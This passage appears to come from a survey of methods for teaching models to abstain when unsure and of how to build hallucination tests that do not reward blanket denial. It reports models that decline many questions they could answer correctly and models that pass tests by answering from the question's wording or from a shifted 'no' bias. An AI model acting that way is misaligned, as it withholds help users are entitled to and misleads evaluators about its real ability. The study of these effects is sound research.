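In the version that worked, the model doesn't choose whether to decline. It gives an answer and a confidence *p*, and a separate program withholds the answer if *p* is below the user's threshold. Wu and colleagues rescaled the scoring rule and averaged it over every threshold from 0 to 1. The result is a simple reward, where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

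reward = *y* − (*p* − *y*)²

The reward gives credit for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.40.

The reward is also higher for a model that can tell its good answers from its bad ones than for one that is equally doubtful about them all. For example, half of a model's answers might have a 90% chance of being right and the other half a 10% chance. If the model states 50% for every answer, it is perfectly calibrated and its average reward is 0.25. If it states 90% and 10% for the respective halves, its average reward is 0.41.

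Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with this reward and compared it with the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and BeyondAIME contains 100 harder problems. Each cell gives the result of ordinary training first and of the confidence reward second:

| Test | Accuracy | AUC of confidence | Calibration error |
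|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.5% → 75.5% | 0.877 → 0.955 | 0.223 → 0.032 |
| AIME 2025 | 60.8% → 62.1% | 0.886 → 0.951 | 0.301 → 0.077 |
| BeyondAIME | 36.1% → 39.5% | 0.786 → 0.902 | 0.560 → 0.177 |

The confidence reward improved discrimination and calibration on all three tests without lowering accuracy. The user sets the threshold afterwards, so a developer doesn't have to fix one level of caution for everyone.

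Ordinary training, with no change to the reward, had already produced much of the same information. This kind of reinforcement learning trains a second network, the critic, to predict whether an answer will be right. Using the critic's prediction as the confidence score gave an AUC of 0.881 on BeyondAIME and a calibration error of only 0.061.

The skill transferred only partly to other subjects. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the model trained with the confidence reward got 5.8% of the answers right. The AUC of its confidence was 0.704, up from 0.561 for the original model, and its calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459. Wu and colleagues describe this error as comparable to that of leading models, a description that fits Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.451) better than Grok 4 (0.307). With the threshold at 50%, the model gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one on 54% of the questions. Withholding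 every answer would have been correct on 94%. So the model ranked its answers better than before, but it was still far too confident in subjects it knew little about.

### Choosing which questions to decline

The other main approach is to choose the "I don't know" examples more carefully. CRaFT, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024 to deal with contradictory training targets, selects them in several steps:

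1. The model answers every question, and the researchers record how often it is right and how certain it is. On open questions, certainty is the similarity between ten sampled answers.
2. They briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on questions that it already answers correctly and with high certainty, then test the copy on everything.
3. They discard the questions that the model originally got wrong but that the copy is getting better at, because an "I don't know" target would soon be out of date.
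4. Among the remaining questions, they keep the correct answers with the highest certainty. They give the wrong answers with the lowest certainty the target "I don't know".
5. They fine-tune the original model on this selection.

The filtered training made models better at choosing what to decline, but refusals rose in seven of the eight comparisons with ordinary refusal tuning. Llama-3-8B declined about 37% of MMLU questions after the filtered training and about 15% after ordinary refusal tuning. If both versions could answer the same questions correctly, about 47% of the extra refusals replaced correct answers. If the extra refusals had been chosen at random from the questions the model attempted after ordinary refusal tuning, about 75% would have replaced correct answers.

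Step 4 also leaves out the model's most confident wrong answers. This removes contradictory examples, but the model then gets no training in declining to give those answers, which are probably the most likely to mislead a user.

CRaFT needs the correct answer to every training question. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, instead used the average log-probability that the model gives to the words of its own answer as a measure of its confidence. They calculated this once, before training, and set the target to "I'm not sure" for the questions with the lowest values. For the rest, the target was the model's original answer, whether right or wrong.

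They compared this with a version that used correctness labels, as in R-Tuning. A model that answers fewer questions usually makes fewer mistakes, so they adjusted the label-free version to answer about the same share of questions as the labelled one. The error rates below are shares of attempted answers:

| Model | Wrong before training | Wrong, trained with labels | Wrong, trained on own doubt | Questions answered with own doubt |
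|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

The confidence intervals of the two trained versions overlap for all six models. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the methods are equally good. They trained each version once, and the small differences in coverage tend to favour the label-free one. Still, labels seem to help little in this setting.

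However, both versions are extremely cautious. If the original models answered nearly every question, the label-free versions lost 43% to 78% of the originals' correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B went from about 56% correct to 32%. Asaria and colleagues report about seven useful abstentions for every one that withheld a correct answer, but the figures in the table imply between 1.6 and 4. The higher ratio presumably comes from a milder setting.

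The signal also misses confident errors, so training on it can't teach a model to doubt them. At one setting, the model was confident enough to give wrong answers to 36% of all questions, and the training then reinforced those answers. Cheang and colleagues found the same problem with errors that rest on a strong association, such as saying Obama was born in Chicago.

### Training on terms that don't exist

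HypoTermInstruct uses questions about invented terms that nobody knows, so there is no need to find out what a particular model knows. The method builds on *HypoTermQA* (2024), which prompts a language model to invent terms by combining at least four or five common words. In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models* (2026), Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel checked such terms against three search engines and a large collection of training text, and cut the list from 909 to 676.

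Questions in the training set either combine an invented term with a real one or use only real terms. The target answer must explain the real terms and say that any invented one doesn't exist. The researchers rejected answers that denied a real term exists, so the training set contains examples of accepting real terms as well as rejecting invented ones.

Their experiment has unusually good controls. They fine-tuned the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B with 100 random combinations of settings. For each combination, they trained once on ordinary instruction data and once with about 13% of that data replaced by HypoTermInstruct, keeping the total size the same. That gives 400 pairs of runs. These are the median changes in percentage points:

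| Model | Invented terms handled correctly | FActScore | MMLU | Explicit refusals on real terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | +0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | +1.84 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-trained | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | +1.41 |

General accuracy on MMLU fell by about a third of a point, a statistically significant drop in only two of the four models. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel had already reported similar losses in *HypoTermInstruct*, a shorter 2025 version of the study. The gain on invented terms was large for Gemma but tiny for Llama.

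The models also said slightly more often that they didn't know a real term. But answers that ignored the real term fell by 1.65 to 5.19 points, so the share of substantive answers rose. This is the most direct check on false abstention among the text-only studies described here. The result is encouraging, although it doesn't show whether the extra answers were right.

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel believe that the training teaches a general ability to recognise missing knowledge. Models may instead learn what an invented term looks like. One of the terms is "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology", and a model could learn to treat any long string of fashionable words as invented. The training and test terms don't overlap, but they come from the same process, so the test can't show which explanation is right. The biography test, FActScore, contains no invented terms, and scores on it rose by less than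 one point, which suggests that little of the skill carries over. A better test would use real but obscure terms that look like the invented ones.

Safety scores fell too, by a median of 1.87 and 2.29 points in the two base models, so becoming more likely to admit ignorance did not make the models more likely to refuse in general. The researchers suggest that the models learned to help whenever they were certain, and that these models are usually certain about harmful topics.

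### A refusal that needed an instruction

Training can also teach a model to refuse because of something in the prompt that is unrelated to the question. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, a model does best to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 10%, so the reward only weakly encourages refusal.

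On TriviaQA, the main version of this training raised Qwen3-4B's correct answers from 33.7% to 45.4% and cut its wrong answers from 65.9% to 28.9%. The model declined some questions it had previously got wrong and apparently answered others correctly, perhaps because the training set included TriviaQA's own training questions. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but correct ones also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. In the study's other model, MiMo-7B, wrong answers dropped quickly at the start of training, and correct answers rose substantially only after that drop had levelled off. Stopping early would therefore have produced a model that had mainly learned to decline.

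In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues included in only half of the training prompts an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested the model without that instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

They conclude that the refusal depended heavily on the instruction, and recommend that developers put such an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before any question. They give few details of the experiment, so other explanations remain possible. For example, reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, so if the model never declined without the instruction, it would never have earned the reward for doing so.

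After TIDE training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals were much less sensitive to instructions. Telling the original model to answer directly raised its rate of unsupported answers from 44.7% to 89.9%. In a TIDE-trained version, the same instruction raised the rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

### Could a model get the targets right from the question alone?

If the wording of a question is enough to predict whether the target is an answer or a refusal, a model can learn to decline without checking anything. The methods differ a great deal in this respect:

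| Method | What decides whether the model should decline or doubt | Is the wording enough? |
|---|---|---|
| TIDE | Whether the image belongs to the question | No |
| Confidence reward | Whether the answer just given is right | Partly |
| CRaFT | Whether the original model was right and how certain it was | Partly |
| Label-free doubt | How probable the original model found its own answer | Partly |
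| HypoTermInstruct | Whether the question contains an invented term | Yes |
| Generic refusals | Whether the question follows an unanswerable template | Yes |

A question's wording gives clues about whether a model will answer it correctly. Long problems and unfamiliar names tend to go with wrong answers, so a model can learn to doubt all such questions. The confidence reward has an advantage over CRaFT and label-free doubt because it scores each new answer during training, while the other two use targets based on what the model knew before training started.

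Only TIDE gives the same question different targets depending on the evidence. A model that always declined would match three quarters of these targets without using the image. Even without the blank images, which are easy to spot, two thirds of the training images call for a refusal. This skew may contribute to TIDE's false abstentions. When the researchers trained on equal numbers of proper and same-domain wrong images, the model declined 10.8% of the proper ones instead of 22.2%, although it also accepted more wrong ones. But random seeds alone can change false abstention by this much, and the researchers report that the method was stable when they varied the sampling ratio.

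The same design could work for text. Each question would appear once with a document that contains the answer and once with a document that doesn't, and the model would have to answer the first time and decline the second. Zhou and colleagues tried something similar in the experiments on retrieved documents described earlier, but they trained the version that learned to decline only with irrelevant documents, and it later declined some questions even when one of the documents contained the answer.

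## How should a test be built so that denial does not pay?

TIDE trains a model to answer a question about one image and to decline the same question about another. A test can also reuse questions across images, and if the right answer to every question depends on the picture, a model gains nothing by learning which answer is usual. It can still gain by changing its threshold for saying no or by picking up clues that the test's makers left behind, so a good test needs several parts, most of which block one shortcut but leave another open.

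### Two pictures and two questions

A model that always says "no" fails every pair in VideoHallucer, but both questions in a pair are about the same video, so a model could still learn which questions sound false and answer without watching. *NaturalBench* (2024), the test used in the VAPR experiments, prevents this by asking the same two questions about each of two pictures. If one picture shows a dog and the other a cat, a model that ignores the pictures answers "Is there a dog?" the same way both times and gets one wrong. The same happens with "Is there a cat?"

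To find pictures that are hard to tell apart, the researchers looked for pairs whose captions two older image-matching models mixed up. ChatGPT wrote the questions and people removed the faulty ones. These are some of the results, in percent:

| | Single answers | Same question, both pictures | Same picture, both questions | All four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 |
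| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.3 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 12.7 |
| Coin toss | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

Nearly every model did worse on pairs that ask one question about two pictures than on pairs that ask two questions about one picture, mainly because models tend to repeat their answer when the picture changes. If a test can include only one kind of pair, it should therefore keep the question the same and change the picture.

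Even with crossing, a model can gain from a change of threshold. The researchers also scored models with a threshold adjusted for each group of four, so that the model had to give each answer exactly twice. GPT-4o's group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 14.4% to 49.7%. No user could make this adjustment, and it raises the chance of guessing a whole group correctly from one in sixteen to one in six. Still, the higher scores show that these models could often rank the answers correctly when their own answers were wrong.

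### Hiding the object

Two different photographs also differ in their settings, so a model might answer "yes" when asked about a cat because it sees a sofa. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes this clue with a test called POPEv2. The test uses 500 photographs from a collection widely used in training, and a second version of each with one object covered by a black patch. For each version, the model is asked whether that object is there. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" for 95.4% of the visible objects and 51% of the hidden ones.

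Li, Zhou and colleagues then trained models with a method called Obliviate, which makes a model less likely to repeat phrases in which it had mentioned absent objects. LLaVA-1.5-7B's correct denials of hidden objects rose from 49.0% to 84.2%, which they take as a sign of more accurate perception. They don't report the trained model's score on visible objects, but its share of "yes" answers implies that the score fell from 95.4% to 82.0%. On 500 hidden objects, fabrications fell from 255 to 79, while on 500 visible objects, false denials rose from 23 to 90.

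By the same calculation, false denials increased in six of the seven models. The exception was Qwen2-VL-2B, the only one that leaned towards "no" before training. Afterwards it answered "yes" more often, and its correct denials fell from 94.2% to 91.6%.

In POPEv2, the black patch appears only in pictures where the right answer is "no", so a model could learn to answer "no" whenever it sees one. There is no sign that models trained with Obliviate learned this, but models trained on similar pictures easily could.

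A photograph that contains both a dog and a cat solves the problem. The tester covers the cat in one copy and the dog in the other, so both copies have a patch and the answer to each question is yes for one copy. This combines the crossed design with the hidden object. The two objects should be about the same size, because otherwise the shape of the patch may reveal what is under it.

### Changing the form of the question

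Dong and colleagues used reversed questions to detect a preference for the word "no", and this test can use them too, for example by asking "Is the dog missing from this picture?" The tester must ask this about pictures in which the dog is visible as well as those in which it is hidden, because a model that denies objects however the question is put would correctly say that a hidden dog is missing.

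Reversed questions can cause errors unrelated to answer bias. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o insert a single "not" into texts, making true ones false and false ones true. They kept 1,950 of the edited texts and asked small models whether each contained a hallucination. Three of the models did worse on these than on the original texts in 17 of 18 comparisons. In the largest part of the test, Mistral-7B called almost every text with an added "not" a hallucination, so it correctly classified 578 of 600 false texts but only 39 of 600 true ones.

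The models had eight billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may cope better. They were also judging statements instead of answering questions about pictures. A tester can check whether a model overlooks negation by showing it pictures in which a dog is plainly visible, then asking both whether there is a dog and whether the dog is missing. A model that overlooks the negation will say "yes" both times, while one that favours "no" will say "no" both times.

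Another option is to make the model choose, with a question like "Which is in the picture, the dog or the cat?", which it can't answer with "no". VidHalluc, the test for video models, uses both yes/no and multiple-choice questions about the same actions. Six of the ten models tested scored at least 20 points higher on multiple choice, including LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B, which scored 26.6% on yes/no questions and 77.6% on multiple choice. People did about equally well on both, with 95.1% on yes/no questions and 93.3% on multiple choice.

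VidHalluc attributes the gap to the context in the answer options, which let a model compare two similar actions instead of judging one alone. I suspect part of the gap comes from the scoring. One model scored only 9.5% on the yes/no questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing on single questions, so a correct result may have required several right answers.

Multiple-choice questions allow other shortcuts. A model can rule out absurd options, and *NaturalBench* found a tendency to pick "B", so the tester should vary the order of the options. Asking a model to choose between a dog and a cat also doesn't test whether it will say that neither is there. An open question such as "What is on the lawn?" gives the model no options to rule out, but the model can avoid errors by saying very little. Reporting separate scores for yes/no, multiple-choice and open questions makes it harder for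 one habit to raise every score.

### Rows for models that never look

Every results table should include the scores a model would get by always saying "no", always saying "yes", always declining, or tossing a coin. These rows take little effort to calculate, and they can also expose a faulty scoring program.

In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) scored InstructBLIP by searching its output for the first "yes" or "no". The model got an F1 of exactly 66.67 in all three versions of POPE, which is the score for always saying "yes". The scoring program had been reading the wrong part of the output. The same model got an F1 between 82 and 88 when they scored it from the probabilities of its first word.

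They found a different fault with LLaVA-1.5-7B. One scoring method compares the probabilities of two forms of "yes" and "no" that this model never produces. On the adversarial version, this method turned 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers into "yes" and lowered F1 from 82.2 to 76.1. Five of the six papers that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed report improvements on this version that are smaller than that drop. None of the six describes how answers were read, so nobody can tell whether the fault affected their results.

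The scoring rule must also cover answers that contain neither "yes" nor "no". *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts an empty answer as "no", so a model that produced no output would be marked correct on every question about an absent object.

### Questions unlike those in training

If the test's false-premise questions resemble those in the training set, a model can recognise their style, as happened with the generic refusals in the TIDE experiments. A tester should therefore hold back whole types of question from training. For example, a model trained on questions about absent objects could be tested on questions about actions that never happen. If a language model wrote the training questions, people could write the test questions. The tester should score the familiar and unfamiliar types separately.

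Another check is to train a text-only model on half of the test's questions and answers, without the pictures, and test it on the other half. *NaturalBench* reports that GPT-3.5, trained this way on six popular tests, did much better than chance and sometimes as well as LLaVA-1.5 trained with the pictures. In MME, for example, the answer to whether an artwork exists in the form of a painting is "yes" 97.5% of the time. On the crossed questions, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance.

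Neither check is complete. Two types of question may share a clue, especially if the same language model wrote both. Published questions eventually end up in training data, and the tester then has to write new ones.

### Moving the original model's threshold

None of this shows whether the trained model has better judgement or only a better-placed threshold for answering "yes". The most direct way to find out is to give the original model the same change in bias. The tester adds a constant to the original model's preference for "yes" over "no" on every question, and adjusts the constant until the model answers "yes" as often as the trained one. The constant contains no information about any picture, so if the trained model does no better than this control, its judgement hasn't improved.

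Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, ran a similar control on decoding methods. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions, where it got 85.5% right without any method. For each method, they calculated its average effect on the preference for "yes" and added that amount to every question:

| Method | Accuracy of the method | Accuracy with its average effect as a constant |
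|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 85.04% | 84.93% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 85.89% | 86.43% |

The constant did better than two of the methods and almost as well as the third. The best constant reached 86.86%, but Bendre and colleagues chose it on the same questions they scored, which slightly inflates the result. A tester should set the constant on separate questions. If a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, the tester can use a rougher control, a sentence asking the model to prefer one answer.

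On POPEv2, the training method Obliviate raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 72.2% to 83.1%. Assuming the equal-width bell curves described earlier, the original model would have reached about 80% if it had said "yes" as often as the trained one. So a new threshold could account for roughly two thirds of the gain, and the rest looks like better discrimination. Running the control would settle this without that assumption.

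For abstention, the tester instead matches coverage, withholding the original model's least confident answers until both models answer the same number of questions. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. They used three models and three sets of factual questions.

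The outcome depended on how the control measured the original model's confidence. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model had got 84% wrong. When the control used the probability of the original model's own words as its confidence, only 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. When it instead measured how much several sampled answers differed in meaning, the figure was 85%. A weak measure of confidence can therefore make it look as if training taught a model when to abstain, so the control needs a strong one.

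TruthRL still made fewer errors at the same coverage, because it had also learned to answer better. The number of errors that remain is:

errors after = errors before − net corrections − wrong answers withheld

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. The control withholds 30 answers, 25 of them wrong, and leaves 15 errors. If the trained model declines equally well but also corrects four of those errors, it leaves 11. It beats the control without being better at choosing what to decline, so the tester should report corrections and correct abstentions separately.

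*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) requires each method to keep more than 97% of the correct answers, instead of fixing coverage, and measures how many confident errors the method removes. A tuned threshold on the model's uncertainty removed only 4.8% to 8.3% of these errors in four model families.

Training also gives a model extra practice, which may help by itself. Asaria and colleagues tested this by training more heavily on the doubtful questions without changing the target to a refusal. The error rate stayed the same, so the extra practice alone didn't explain the improvement.

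### More than one penalty

Any single score puts a price on declining. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out, accuracy treats an abstention like a wrong answer, the share of questions answered wrongly treats it like a correct one, and the difference between the two puts it halfway. They compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Their net scores, out of 100, depend on how many points a wrong answer loses:

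| Penalty for a wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 5% | 4.95 | 4.90 | 4.80 | 4.50 |
| Answers 80% | 72 | 64 | 48 | 0 |

The cautious model scores higher only if the test deducts more than about 8.4 points for a wrong answer. A reader who knows how much harm errors do can pick the right column. On yes/no questions, fabrications and false denials need separate penalties.

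The test should also state the penalty in the instructions and record how coverage changes, since many models barely respond to a stated penalty. TruthRL's coverage hardly changed even when Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

A tester could still pick penalties that favour one model. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) prefer to show the whole curve, which plots correct answers kept against errors made, in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5%, the model must withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even with an AUC of 0.85, it must withhold about 28% of them.

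### A plan with 200 pairs

A small version of this test needs 100 photographs, each with two objects of similar size. Hiding one object at a time gives 200 pictures. Asking about both objects in every picture gives 400 yes/no questions, or 200 pairs in which the question stays the same and the picture changes. Each picture also gets a question asking which of the two objects is visible.

Suppose the original model affirms 90% of visible objects and 50% of hidden ones. One kind of training only raises its threshold, while another improves its grounding. The table shows the results to expect if the model follows equal-width bell curves and its answers are independent:

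| | Visible objects affirmed (of 200) | Hidden objects denied (of 200) | Pairs correct (of 200) | All four correct (of 100) | Right choice (of 200) | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Always "yes" | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Coin toss | 100 | 100 | 50 | 6 | 100 | 50% |
| Original model | 180 | 100 | 90 | 20 | 164 | 70% |
| Trained to deny | 134 | 160 | 107 | 29 | 164 | 43.5% |
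| Original, threshold moved to match | 134 | 160 | 107 | 29 | 164 | 43.5% |
| Better grounded | 180 | 160 | 144 | 52 | 187 | 55% |
| Original, threshold moved to match | 157 | 137 | 108 | 29 | 164 | 55% |

A test with only hidden objects would give both trained models 160 out of 200. The pair score separates them, but it also gives the model trained to deny 17 more pairs than the original. The control shows that those 17 pairs came from the threshold alone. The better grounded model gets 36 more pairs than its own control. It also makes 23 more correct choices. Training to deny adds none, because choosing between two objects doesn't depend on the threshold for saying "yes".

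The tester then repeats the 400 questions with reversed wording, so that "no" now means the object is there. If the model trained to deny has only learned to favour the word "no", it will now claim that many hidden objects are there. The tester should draw about 50 of the pairs from a type that the training never used and score them separately. For a model that can decline, the table also needs columns for coverage and for the net score at several penalties.

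With 200 pairs, the margin of error on the pair score is about seven percentage points. A test of that size can detect a gap of 36 pairs, but not the gains of two or three points that many papers report. Halving the margin requires four times as many pairs. The 50 pairs of the new type are enough to detect only a large drop.

### Objections to the design

Users don't ask about absent things exactly half the time, so a balanced test may favour the wrong model. The answer is to report visible and hidden objects separately, so that readers can weight them to suit their own use. If a share *q* of real questions have false premises, then:

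expected accuracy = (1 − *q*) × accuracy on visible objects + *q* × accuracy on hidden objects

In the plan above, the model trained to deny gives more right answers than the original only if *q* is above about 43%. If 5% of questions have false premises, it gets 68% right and the original gets 88%. The better grounded model does at least as well as both, whatever the share of false premises. But reweighting can't correct for difficulty. *NaturalBench* uses pictures chosen to be easy to confuse, and ordinary photographs may cause far fewer errors.

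Paired scores can also seem harsh, because one wrong answer fails a whole group. OpenAI's o3 got 86.1% of single answers right but only 55.1% of the groups of four. If its errors were independent, we would expect it to get 0.861⁴, or 55.0%, of the groups right, so occasional errors could explain its whole result. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same calculation gives 20.5%, well above its actual 12.7%. It fails more groups than independent errors would produce, as a model that repeats its answers would. The calculation is only a guide, since a mix of easy and hard groups raises the group score and can hide some bias, but it is a good reason to report both scores.

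Open-ended answers need a judge, and judges make mistakes. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI judges with human labels on 900 answers to factual questions. When asked whether the reference answer supported everything in a response, GPT-5.4 marked as hallucinated 381 answers that a person had accepted. Many such answers were correct but added a true detail that the short reference lacked. When asked about factual correctness instead, it wrongly marked only 76, but the number of hallucinations it missed rose from 4 to 47. Claude Opus 4.7's judgments changed much less between the two instructions.

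Valjakka and colleagues didn't study false-premise questions, but a judge can clearly misgrade the answers to them. A good correction often adds a detail, as in "There is no cat, but the dog has a red collar." A strict judge may count the collar as a hallucination. A lenient one may give full credit to "I can't see a cat, but its collar looks red", which rejects the premise and then accepts it. A right-or-wrong label can't record such a partial correction, so the judge needs a separate category for it. Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking any judge against a small set of human labels before using it. For this test, that set should include both true and false premises, because a judge that rewards denial would bring back the bias that the pairs remove.
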